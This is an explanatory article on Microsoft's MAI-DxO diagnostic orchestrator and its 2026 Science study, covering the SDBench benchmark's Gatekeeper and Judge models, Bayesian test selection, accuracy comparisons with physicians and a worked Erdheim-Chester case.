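# Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnostic system and its October 2026 study in Science

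## What did Microsoft publish, and what is sequential diagnosis?

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a software system that makes one language model act as a panel of doctors working on a case together. On 22 October 2026 the journal *Science* published a test of it, "Sequential diagnosis with language models", by fifteen researchers at Microsoft. MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Generalist physicians, such as primary care doctors, who do not specialise in the disease at issue, scored 36.1%, even though they could look things up. On a separate set of more typical cases from an emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. Both tests were simulations in which the system and the doctors sent typed questions and test orders to a program that held the records of past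 patients, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The results therefore do not show whether hospital patients would fare any better, as EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

### How a diagnosis takes shape

Patients rarely arrive with all the relevant facts in order, so doctors choose each question or test in light of earlier answers. This process is called sequential diagnosis. A doctor hears the main complaint, thinks of a few diseases that might explain it, and asks questions that would help tell them apart. The answers suggest what to look for in the physical examination, the examination suggests a test, and the test result may lead the doctor to ask new questions. Along the way, the doctor keeps a list of the diseases that could explain the findings so far, ranked by likelihood, which is called the differential diagnosis.

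The *Science* paper began as a preprint, a version that researchers post publicly before a journal has reviewed it. In the preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the skills that sequential diagnosis requires. A diagnostician has to find the most informative question or test, weigh its value against its cost and the burden on the patient, and recognise when the evidence is good enough to stop.

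A transcript in the preprint shows a differential changing as results come in. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and Microsoft ran MAI-DxO on her case on 26 June 2025, the day NEJM published it. The system spent three rounds on questions about her symptoms, medicines, family and earlier scans. The scans had found thickened soft tissue around her kidneys and the main artery from her heart. At that point the differential had three entries:

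- IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that leaves scar-like tissue in the organs;
- Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes invade tissue;
- lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

MAI-DxO then ordered an inexpensive blood test for IgG4, an antibody whose level often rises in IgG4-related disease. The result was 62 milligrams per decilitre, inside the normal range of 4 to 86. IgG4-related disease fell to the bottom of the list and Erdheim-Chester disease rose to the top. Only now did the system order something invasive, a needle biopsy of the tissue around the kidneys, together with X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the biopsy sample. The biopsy showed the foamy histiocytes that the panel had named in advance as proof of Erdheim-Chester disease, and the X-rays showed the symmetrical bone hardening that is typical of it. (The simulation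 invented the IgG4, biopsy and X-ray results to fit the case, because the published account did not contain them.)

### Earlier programs for sequential diagnosis

Researchers were programming computers to do this kind of reasoning long before language models existed. G. Anthony Gorry and G. Octo Barnett published "Experience with a model of sequential diagnosis" in 1968. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and colleagues developed Pathfinder, a system for pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Horvitz is also the last-named author of the *Science* paper.

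Programs in this tradition used probability to update the differential and decision theory to choose the next step. The updating follows Bayes' rule, in which the new probability of a disease is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that the disease would produce the finding:

P(disease | finding) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding | disease)

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 60% chance of having disease A and a 40% chance of having disease B, and a certain test comes back positive in 10% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. A positive result gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and B a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Dividing each weight by their total gives new probabilities of 16% for A and 84% for B. A negative result would instead give 87% for A and 13% for B. A test that came back positive equally often in both diseases would leave the probabilities at 60%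 and 40%, however advanced or expensive it was.

In decision theory, this becomes a rule for ordering tests. A test's expected benefit is how much it would improve later decisions, averaged over its possible results. Its burden is the money, delay and discomfort it involves. The program picks the available test whose expected benefit most exceeds its burden, and stops when no remaining test's expected benefit exceeds its burden.

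These programs were difficult to build because someone had to supply P(finding | disease) for every pairing. A program that covered 60 diseases and 100 findings would need 6,000 figures, even without accounting for findings that tend to occur together. Nori and colleagues say such systems performed at an expert level in kidney medicine, pathology and trauma care. They attribute the lack of wider adoption to practical engineering problems, above all the need to collect detailed probabilities from experts.

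### Language models and orchestrators

A language model can produce a plausible differential from a description of a patient without anyone having to fill in a table of probabilities. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and in doing so it has absorbed a great deal of medicine. The drawback is that it writes its ranking out as text, whereas Pathfinder's rankings came from an explicit calculation that a critic could check line by line. The preprint describes MAI-DxO as updating its probabilities in a Bayesian manner, but the transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case lists three diseases in order, without probabilities.

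An orchestrator is software that directs one or more calls to a language model through set roles and steps, without retraining the model. MAI-DxO gives a single model five medical roles, including one that updates the list of possible diagnoses and one that argues against the leading diagnosis. The underlying model, called the base model in this field, can be replaced, and Microsoft has run the same orchestrator on models from several companies.

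### What earlier tests left out

Developers have usually measured medical AI with examination questions. A typical question summarizes the complaint, history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph and offers a short list of answers. Whoever wrote the question has already decided what to ask the patient and which findings to mention, and the list includes the correct disease. Dominic King, who leads the health unit at Microsoft AI, told Reuters that AI now gets perfect scores on multiple-choice tests, and added, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). Nori and colleagues argue that such tests may overstate a model's competence because they can hide serious faults: settling on a diagnosis too early, ordering tests indiscriminately, or clinging to a first impression.

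Some research teams had already dropped the answer list while keeping the summary. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, used NEJM cases of the same type that Microsoft later chose. According to the preprint, their model received each case as a compact written summary and had to name ten possible diagnoses. A study published in *Science* in April 2026 came closer to how a case unfolds in a hospital. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston graded an OpenAI model's diagnoses at three moments, from arrival in the emergency department to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Some of the cases came from real patients whom the hospital had already treated. The doctors on duty had chosen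 the questions and tests for those patients, and the model worked with what they had found.

A test that scores only the final diagnosis may miss weaknesses in the steps before it. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested language models on several stages of clinical reasoning and found that they were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at drawing up the differential. HealthDay summarised the work in *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

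An example from the *Science* paper, which 字母榜 (2026) retells in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, shows why the choice of questions matters. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the orchestrator, concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered one test after another and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier gastric bypass and a diet with very little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy. A summary that opened with the operation and the diet would have revealed most of the answer. Microsoft's researchers picked this case, so it illustrates the difference between the two approaches but doesn't show how often that difference matters.

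### The NEJM cases

In a clinicopathological conference, a long-standing medical teaching exercise, a doctor reasons aloud through a real patient's case without knowing the outcome. A pathologist or another colleague then reveals the diagnosis and the evidence for it. NEJM publishes these conferences as the *Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital*. Microsoft used 304 consecutive cases from the 2017 to 2025 records.

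The diagnoses run from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormonally active tumour. The cases are hard partly because the journal selects patients who puzzled their own doctors and from whom readers can learn something. One case may also require knowledge of oncology and the next of toxicology or infectious disease, and no single doctor knows all these fields well. In ordinary practice, a generalist who suspected cancer would form some first ideas and then refer the patient to an oncologist, who would order the decisive tests. In Microsoft's version, the generalist has to reach the diagnosis alone, starting from two or three sentences. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, failing lungs, shadows on a chest image and a high proportion of red cells in the blood, and the participant has to ask for everything else.

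### From preprint to *Science*

Microsoft announced the system on 30 June 2025, the same month the preprint appeared. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the NEJM cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

The preprint gave several accuracy figures for MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3 model, and these have since caused some confusion. The "80%" in the abstract is 79.9% rounded, from a setting in which the system tracked its spending on tests against a budget. Accuracy was 81.9% with no budget, which the preprint calls the standard configuration. The highest figure, 85.5%, came from having several panels work on the same case independently and a further panel choose the final diagnosis. The 21 physicians, who were told not to use search engines or any other outside help, averaged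 19.9%.

*Science* reportedly received the manuscript on 4 April 2026 and accepted it on 10 August, ten weeks before publication. Both versions list the same fifteen authors, but much of the content changed between them.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | No | Yes |
| Base model behind the main results | o3 | Best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 |
| MAI-DxO on NEJM cases | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on the setting | 83.2% |
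| Physicians without references | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with references | Not tested | 36.1% |
| Emergency department cases | Not tested | 80.3% for MAI-DxO, 46.8% for physicians |

The information on the newer base models comes from Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, and the 22% figure for unaided physicians comes from EconoTimes.

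MAI-DxO's score barely changed, and the new 83.2% is within the range that the preprint reported with the older o3. The doctors' scores changed more, with physicians who had access to reference materials scoring well above those who did not. This is why the claim fell from "four times" as accurate in 2025 to "more than twice" in 2026 (83.2 divided by 36.1 is 2.3). The "four times" figure, which still circulates, compares MAI-DxO with doctors who could not look anything up.

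Both additions to the study address limitations that Nori and colleagues had acknowledged in their preprint. They had barred the physicians from searching because the NEJM cases and their solutions are online, but conceded that doctors in practice use search engines, textbooks and colleagues. They had also written that they did not know whether gains on rare, difficult cases would carry over to everyday conditions, and the emergency department cases are a first test of this.

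Peer review matters more than usual here because Microsoft's researchers built both the system and the test used to evaluate it. The team was still exploring a public release of the test in the preprint, but outsiders can now examine it too, because Nori, Daswani and colleagues have made its code available through *SDBench*, the benchmark's project page. Anyone can run it on five invented practice cases. The NEJM cases require a licence from the journal, and the emergency department cases are open only to researchers who complete training and sign a data use agreement.

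## How does the benchmark turn a written case into a test?

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, turns each NEJM case into a typed exchange between a participant, either a doctor or an AI system, and a language model called the Gatekeeper. The Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. When the participant commits to a diagnosis, a second language model, the Judge, grades it against the published diagnosis. Every accuracy figure for MAI-DxO and for the doctors therefore depends on how well these two models work.

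### One encounter, step by step

An encounter opens with a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman admitted to hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs have not helped. Some summaries include more, such as the one for the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, which mentioned the thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. That detail narrowed the search before anyone asked a question.

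The participant can then do three things:

- ask questions about the patient's history or physical examination, in ordinary language, such as whether she has travelled recently;
- order tests, naming each one;
- give a final diagnosis, which ends the encounter.

A participant has to name the specific test they want, such as a complete blood count, because a request for "blood work" is politely refused. The participant decides when to stop, and the doctors in the preprint had no limit on time or the number of tests. A separate program adds up what the visits and tests would have cost.

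An AI system could send several questions or several test orders in one turn, but not a mix of the two, and MAI-DxO's instructions limited it to five questions or three tests at a time. Doctors made one request at a time in a chat window, because that was easier to use. To check whether this difference mattered, Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO both ways on the 56 most recent cases. Its accuracy was 83.9% either way, but its tests cost less when it ordered them one at a time ($3,991 per case, against $5,084), presumably because an early result can make a later test unnecessary. They kept the batches for their main results because clinicians told them that doctors usually order several tests together to spare the patient discomfort and waiting.

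### How Microsoft divided the cases

Because the 304 cases are consecutive, Microsoft had little room to pick ones that suited its system. It split them by date. Developers could study the older 248 and test different versions of MAI-DxO on them. The 56 most recent, from 2024 and 2025, were held out. The development team did not see them, and nobody ran any version of the system on them until the methods were final.

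This precaution is standard in machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. MAI-DxO's developers did not retrain the base model, but they did write and revise its instructions, which can also fit the known cases too closely. For example, if several of the 248 cases involved an unusual poison, a developer who noticed might add a reminder to ask about poisons, which would raise the score on those cases without helping to diagnose the next hundred patients. MAI-DxO performed about as well on the held-out cases as on the development cases, which suggests that this kind of fitting was not a large problem. The developers chose the newest cases partly because many of them appeared after the base models' training had ended and so could not have been in the training data.

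The full set of 304 cases also measures accuracy more precisely than the 56 held-out cases. For a system whose true accuracy is about 83%, chance variation in the choice of cases gives a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points with 304 cases and 10 points with 56. A small difference between two systems on the held-out cases alone is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate. Microsoft's headline figures for AI systems use all 304 cases, while the doctors in the preprint saw only the held-out ones.

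On the benchmark's project page, Nori and colleagues now describe separate groups of training, validation and test cases. Other researchers can use the training cases to develop their own systems. The published results cover only the validation and test cases.

### What the Gatekeeper reveals

The preprint's Gatekeeper was o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Physicians helped write its rules, which limit it to the information a real clinician could obtain from the question asked or the test ordered. It reports results without interpreting them or commenting on the diagnosis. It withholds a scan's findings until the participant orders the scan. It discloses pathognomonic findings, which occur in only one disease and so settle the diagnosis, only when the participant requests the exact test that would show them.

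The rules are needed because the people who write up NEJM cases already know the diagnosis. A published case may describe a scan together with the specialist's reading of it, or mention early on a detail that only later turned out to matter. A participant who could read the full text would benefit from that hindsight.

The Gatekeeper answers in medical language even when the question is for the patient. MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old woman to describe her main problems in her own words, and the reply listed "progressive dyspnea on exertion" and "orthopnea requiring three pillows" (breathlessness on effort and when lying flat). Nori and colleagues compare this to reading a medical record. Participants therefore don't have to work out what a patient means by "a funny feeling in my chest", which takes up much of a real consultation. Doctors and AI systems received the same style of reply, so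 the task was easier for both.

The rule about scans was looser in practice than it sounds. In the same transcript, MAI-DxO asked whether the woman had had any recent scans and what they showed. The Gatekeeper replied with the findings of two CT scans and an MRI scan, although MAI-DxO had not ordered any of them. This is fairly realistic, since a doctor can also ask for old reports, but it means that a participant could get the findings of expensive scans for only the cost of asking questions, which matters for the later comparison of costs.

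### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

In early trials, doctors and language models often asked for details or tests that the published case did not mention, and the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply worked as a hint, because participants could infer that the patient's own doctors had probably not ordered the test and that the solution lay elsewhere. It also discouraged people who were reasoning well but had taken a different route from the article's.

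The case of the 63-year-old woman shows both problems. MAI-DxO ordered an IgG4 level and a needle biopsy, and her published case included neither. If the Gatekeeper had answered "Not Available" to the IgG4 request, a participant could have guessed that her doctors reached the diagnosis without it, and that IgG4-related disease was therefore unlikely. The biopsy was a sensible way to reach the right diagnosis, but the system would have been stuck without a result.

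Microsoft therefore changed the Gatekeeper so that it makes up a realistic result whenever the article has none. The invented result has to fit the rest of the case, and nothing in the reply shows the participant that it is invented. In the woman's transcript, Microsoft labelled 12 of the 21 replies as synthetic and the other 9 as real.

### Do the invented results favour the right answer?

The Gatekeeper's file includes the final diagnosis, so the results it invents may point the participant towards that diagnosis more clearly than real results would have. They have to point towards it to some extent, because they must fit the disease. A patient with Erdheim-Chester disease has abnormal histiocytes in the affected tissue. A Gatekeeper that didn't know the diagnosis might invent a biopsy showing lymphoma, and the case would then have no fair solution.

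All three invented test results in the woman's case (the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the leg X-rays) pointed toward the correct diagnosis. Two invented answers, about her medicines and how much urine she passed, indicated diabetes insipidus, a hormonal disorder that Erdheim-Chester disease can cause. The other seven invented answers were mostly unremarkable, such as an office job and no history of liver or kidney trouble. An answer labelled synthetic may still borrow some details from the article. There is some evidence that the invented biopsy was accurate. A genetic test result taken from the article showed a mutation typical of the disease in histiocytes from the woman's own tissue, so her doctors had seen the kind of cells that the invented biopsy described.

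Real tests mislead more often than this. A needle can miss the diseased tissue, and many patients with a disease lack one of its typical signs. The test in the earlier worked example is positive in 80% of patients with disease B. If 100 patients with disease B took it in a hospital, 20 would get a negative result, which in that example raised the probability of the wrong disease to 87%. A Gatekeeper that had disease B on file and always returned the typical result would give all 100 a positive result.

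Doctors and AI systems used the same Gatekeeper, so any such help was available to both, but they may not have benefited equally. A participant who orders more tests that are missing from the article receives more invented results. Typical results also help most when the participant already suspects the right disease and orders the test that would confirm it, which the AI did more often in this study. The preprint does not give separate accuracy figures for cases that depended on invented results, though Microsoft's labels would make it possible to calculate them.

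The preprint reports that a panel of physicians checked 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some real and some invented, for outright leaks. They looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests nobody had ordered, interpretations of results, and pathognomonic findings that came too early. They flagged eight replies (1.6%) but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

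This suggests that blatant leaks are rare, but 508 replies cannot rule them out. When a check of *n* items finds no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/508, or about 0.6% of replies, if the 508 were a fair sample. At that rate, leaks would affect roughly 8% of the doctors' encounters, because they made about 14 requests per case.

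The check is less useful for showing whether the invented results are too helpful overall. A single X-ray report with typical findings looks ordinary, so a reviewer would have no reason to flag it. The problem would show up only if someone compared, across many cases, how often the Gatekeeper's invented test results were misleading with how often the same tests give misleading results in real patients.

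A stricter rule could require invented results to be neutral, favouring no disease over another. This would stop the Gatekeeper from helping too much, but it would unfairly penalise some participants for ordering good tests. For example, neutral leg X-rays would have counted against Erdheim-Chester disease in a woman who had it. On the project page for the *Science* version, Nori and colleagues say that the Gatekeeper returns a "realistic synthetic result" when the case lacks a real one, but they do not mention requiring this result to be neutral.

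### How the Judge grades a diagnosis

The Judge grades each answer on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. Two doctors can describe the same disease in different words, so a program that looked for an exact match would mark many good answers wrong. In the preprint, the Judge was OpenAI's o3 model with access to the whole case file. The grade depends on the disease itself, its cause, its location in the body, how specific the answer is and whether anything is missing.

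The table below gives a shortened version of the scale. Its last column applies the scale to an imagined patient whose endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, is caused by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

| Score | Meaning | Possible answer for the imagined patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the published diagnosis, or more specific with only related details added | *Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis |
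| 4 | Right disease, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | Right general category, but with a major error in the cause, site or another key detail | Fungal endocarditis |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common | A leaking heart valve, with no cause given |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Asthma |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. Nori and colleagues chose this cutoff because a diagnosis that scores 4 would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged, whereas an error that scores 3 would change the further tests or the outlook. In the example, a doctor who diagnosed bacterial endocarditis would give antibiotics, while one who diagnosed fungal endocarditis would give the wrong drugs.

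The line is not always this clear. Different bacteria need different antibiotics, so a heart specialist might reject an answer that doesn't name the bacterium. The preprint treats the two wordings as equivalent because they would lead to the same treatment decisions. A strict reader could disagree with some of the 4s, but the same standard applied to MAI-DxO and the doctors.

The scale also discourages guessing. An answer that names the right disease and an unrelated one scores only 3, so a participant deciding between two diseases cannot list both and be marked correct. This is stricter than the test used by McDuff and colleagues, which allowed ten guesses.

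### How often the Judge agreed with physicians

The preprint's main results came from MAI-DxO running on o3, and the Judge also ran on o3. A model might grade answers that resemble its own too leniently, so physicians at Microsoft independently graded 112 diagnoses as a check. Half were the answers of the most accurate version of MAI-DxO to the 56 held-out cases, and the other half were doctors' answers to the same cases, one picked at random for each case. The researchers then reduced every grade to correct or incorrect and compared the physicians' grades with the Judge's.

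The Judge and the physicians disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses. In four of these, the physicians thought the Judge had marked a correct answer as wrong. The researchers did not report that the Judge had been too generous to the AI, which would have been more worrying.

The preprint expresses the agreement as Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck. If two graders each pass nearly every answer, they will agree nearly all the time even if neither reads the answers carefully. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

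κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'.

MAI-DxO's lower kappa mostly reflects how often the AI was right, not less reliable grading by the Judge. Suppose the Judge passed 49 of MAI-DxO's 56 answers and the physicians passed the same 49 plus three more. They would agree on 53 of 56, or 94.6%. Graders who passed that many answers would agree 82.1% of the time by chance, because most answers would get a pass from both. Kappa would then be (0.946 − 0.821) / (1 − 0.821), or 0.70, the reported value. The doctors' answers were mostly wrong, but the split between right and wrong was not quite as uneven, so chance agreement was lower and a similar number of disagreements gave a higher kappa.

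Grading errors on this scale would not change the main finding. With 56 cases, each answer is worth 1.8 percentage points. Even if all five disagreements had been errors in MAI-DxO's favour, correcting them would lower its accuracy by about 9 points, and the gap between MAI-DxO and the unaided doctors in the preprint was around 60 points. The check is still limited, because the grading physicians worked for the company that built the system and saw only 56 of the doctors' 764 diagnoses.

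### What Microsoft has released

The public code includes the program that runs the encounters, and the instructions and code for the Gatekeeper and the Judge. It also includes a simple diagnostic agent, which is a base model (GPT-5 by default) given a short, plain instruction. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported that Microsoft was also making its algorithm for estimating test costs available to researchers.

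The project page lists no code for MAI-DxO itself, so other research groups cannot use the listed code to rerun the system that scored 83.2%. A group with a licence for the NEJM cases can test GPT-5 or another model without an orchestrator, and can write an orchestrator based on Microsoft's published description. The five invented practice cases are for trying out the software, and Nori and colleagues say they are unsuitable for reporting diagnostic performance.

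Groups that want to compare scores will also need to use the same settings. In the released version, the user chooses a configuration that fixes the Gatekeeper and the Judge. A different Gatekeeper could invent different test results for the same patient, and a different Judge could give a 3 to a diagnosis that another would give a 4, so two systems could get different scores even if they were equally good at diagnosis.

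## How does MAI-DxO reach a diagnosis?

Before each move, MAI-DxO has its base model play five doctors with different jobs and write a short discussion among them.

Nori and colleagues designed this panel with advice from physicians and refined its instructions mainly on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model older than o3. The *Science* version has the same five roles, according to 字母榜. Antipov reported in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026) that this version's main tests ran on GPT-5.

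### The five roles

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the differential. It ranks the three most likely diseases by probability and revises the list after every new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, choosing those that best separate the leading diseases.
- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite. It points out evidence that does not fit, warns when the panel may be clinging to its first idea, and suggests tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
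- Dr. Stewardship watches the cost. It proposes a cheaper test where one would be just as informative, and it can veto an expensive test that is unlikely to reveal much.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel has not contradicted itself. It works silently, so its checks do not appear in transcripts.

Lapid describes the system as a simulated panel of clinical experts. Its five doctors divide the work by task, and none of them has a medical specialty. They all have the same knowledge, unlike the participants in a hospital case conference, where one doctor may recognise a disease that the others have never seen. The panel can only change how the base model uses its existing knowledge, so no role can suggest a rare disease that the model has never learned about.

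MAI-DxO controls what the model writes before it acts, because everything a language model writes depends on the text before it. When Microsoft tests a base model without MAI-DxO, it uses a short, plain baseline prompt that describes the model's role as a diagnostic assistant, explains how to format questions and test orders, and instructs it to gather enough information to reach a diagnosis. With only this prompt, the model can go straight from a blood result to the next order. Under MAI-DxO, it must first write a ranked list of possible diagnoses, an objection and a comment on cost, all of which can influence what it orders. Reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 already work through a problem at length before they answer, so MAI-DxO probably redirects their reasoning more than it adds to it.

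Nori and colleagues read various cases in which MAI-DxO and o3 alone reached different answers. They found that o3 alone seemed to keep its initial diagnosis, while MAI-DxO often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and revised it. They attribute this to the Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger roles. That reading of the transcripts is plausible, but the preprint does not report how often this happened, and none of the MAI-DxO variants it tests leaves out just one role, which would show that role's effect.

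### One round of the panel

A case runs as a loop:

1. The model reads the Gatekeeper's latest reply along with everything it has learned so far.
2. As Dr. Hypothesis, it revises the three leading diseases.
3. As Dr. Test-Chooser, it proposes tests that would tell those diseases apart.
4. As Dr. Challenger, it looks for evidence against the favourite and for a test that could overturn it.
5. As Dr. Stewardship, it replaces or removes tests that are poor value. As Dr. Checklist, it checks the names of the tests and the consistency of the reasoning.
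6. The panel settles on one action: asking up to five questions, ordering up to three tests, or giving a diagnosis if it is certain enough.
7. If the panel has chosen questions or tests, the Gatekeeper answers them and the loop returns to step 1.
8. If the panel has chosen a diagnosis, the software asks the model whether it is sure. The model can go back to asking questions and ordering tests, or it can repeat the diagnosis and end the case.

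Nori and colleagues call the discussion in steps 2 to 5 a "Chain of Debate". They do not say whether the software calls the model separately for each role or has it write all the roles in one reply.

They also give no figure for how certain the panel must be in step 6. The model judges its own certainty, so an overconfident base model would tend to stop too early. The question in step 8 offers some protection against this, and King and Nori describe the system as verifying its own reasoning before it proceeds. But the same model does the checking, so if it has misread the case, it may well do so again.

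### Bayes' rule and the value of a test

The instructions for Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Test-Chooser describe in words what the older diagnostic programs calculated. Those calculations are still useful because they show what good answers from these two roles would look like.

When only two diseases are in question, Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of one disease divided by the probability of the other:

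new odds = old odds × P(finding | first disease) / P(finding | second disease)

IgG4-related disease and Erdheim-Chester disease led the list for the 63-year-old woman in the preprint's transcript. This example uses made-up figures and assumes that these were the only candidates. A doctor thinks there is a 60% chance of IgG4-related disease and a 40% chance of Erdheim-Chester disease, so the odds are 60/40, or 1.5, in favor of IgG4-related disease. The blood level of IgG4 is raised in 70% of patients with IgG4-related disease and 10% of patients with Erdheim-Chester disease, so it is normal in 30% and 90% of them, respectively.

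If the level is normal, the doctor multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.90, or one third. The new odds are 0.5, so Erdheim-Chester disease is now more likely (67%), but the doctor cannot yet rule out IgG4-related disease (33%). If the level is raised, the doctor instead multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.10, or 7, and the chance of IgG4-related disease rises to 91%.

The doctor can also work out what the test is worth before ordering it. One simple measure is how much it improves the chance of naming the right disease:

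value of a test = average chance of being right after the result − chance of being right now

| Result | How likely the result is | Best diagnosis afterwards | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised IgG4 | 46% | IgG4-related disease | 91% |
| Normal IgG4 | 54% | Erdheim-Chester disease | 67% |

With the test, the doctor would be right an average of 0.46 × 0.91 + 0.54 × 0.67, or 78%, of the time. Without it, the doctor would pick IgG4-related disease and be right 60% of the time, so the test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by 18 percentage points. A fuller calculation would also include the harm from each mistake, since some wrong treatments are worse than others.

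The same test can be worth nothing to a doctor who is already confident. If the starting chance of IgG4-related disease were 90%, a normal result would lower it to 75% and a raised result would increase it to over 98%. The doctor would give the same diagnosis either way and be right 90% of the time with or without the test, so by this measure there would be no reason to order it. Dr. Stewardship is supposed to veto tests like this.

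Any probability MAI-DxO writes down is an estimate, because the model responds to its instructions with text and does not compute the probability exactly. The preprint describes no table of how often each disease produces each finding, and no code that applies the formula. Nothing forces the model's estimates to be consistent with one another or with the published rates for a test.

### Five ways to run the panel

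Nori and colleagues tested five variants of MAI-DxO. All of them use the same underlying structure, with some abilities switched on or off:

- Instant answer: the panel gives a diagnosis from the opening summary alone.
- Questions only: the panel can question the patient but cannot order tests, so the cost is that of a single visit.
- Budgeted: the panel has a maximum budget. A separate call to a language model keeps track of spending and estimates the price of each test, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing these estimates.
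- No budget: the full panel works without cost tracking or a spending limit.
- Ensemble: several panels work on the same case independently, and one more panel chooses the final diagnosis from their answers.

The no-budget version also includes Dr. Stewardship, but it doesn't see the estimated dollar prices that the budgeted panel sees, so it has to judge whether a test is expensive from the model's general knowledge.

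The ensemble is useful because a language model's output involves some chance, so two runs on the same patient may ask different questions and reach different answers. Combining runs helps most when they fail on different cases. If three panels were each right 82% of the time, about the rate of the no-budget version on o3, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least two would be right in 91% of cases. The ensemble scored 85.5%. The comparison is rough because the preprint does not give the number of panels and the final panel does not have to follow the majority. Still, it suggests that the panels often failed on the same cases, as expected when they all run on one model.

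An ensemble would also be hard on a real patient, who would have to undergo every test that any of the panels ordered. Its test cost is the total for those tests, with duplicates counted once. The extra computing matters much less, since Nori and colleagues put the price of running o3 at about 15 cents per case.

### The Erdheim-Chester case, round by round

NEJM published the 63-year-old woman's case as Case 18-2025, and the transcript of MAI-DxO's run on it is the most detailed record of how the panel works. Microsoft ran the case the day it was published, so the solution could not have been in the model's training data. The table below separates the replies taken from the article from those the Gatekeeper invented.

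| Round | What MAI-DxO asked for | Real replies | Invented replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five questions, about her main problems, how they developed, other symptoms, medicines and past operations | Two months of worsening breathlessness, a dry cough, swelling, thirst and heavy urination | A list of medicines that included desmopressin; several past procedures |
| 2 | Five questions, about dry eyes and salivary glands, joints and skin, work and surroundings, smoking and alcohol, and family illness | No tobacco and three glasses of wine a week; a son with lupus | Dry mouth but not dry eyes; stiff hands from long-standing arthritis; an office job |
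| 3 | Five questions, about urine volume and desmopressin, recent scans, abdominal pain, liver and kidney trouble, and lumps | Thickened tissue around the kidneys, aorta and heart; a bulky pancreas | A diagnosis of diabetes insipidus; no pain, no liver or kidney trouble, no lumps |
| 4 | Three orders for blood tests | Normal white cells; raised markers of inflammation | A normal IgG4 level |
| 5 | A needle biopsy, leg X-rays and a genetic test on the biopsy sample | A BRAF V600E mutation in the histiocytes | Foamy histiocytes in the biopsy; symmetrical hardening of the leg bones |

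MAI-DxO asked 15 questions over three rounds before it ordered any tests. The transcript shows no discussion for these rounds, but the questions suggest what it was considering. After the woman reported a dry mouth, it asked about dry eyes and swollen salivary glands, which can accompany a dry mouth in some autoimmune diseases. In the third round it asked about the pancreas, kidneys, aorta and lymph nodes, and about painless lumps near the eyes and salivary glands. IgG4-related disease often affects these parts of the body.

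The Gatekeeper's invented list of medicines included desmopressin, a treatment for diabetes insipidus. MAI-DxO followed up with a question about why the woman was taking it, and the Gatekeeper invented another reply, that specialists had confirmed diabetes insipidus. This fits the thirst and heavy urination in the article, but it gave MAI-DxO a firm diagnosis that is a recognised sign of Erdheim-Chester disease.

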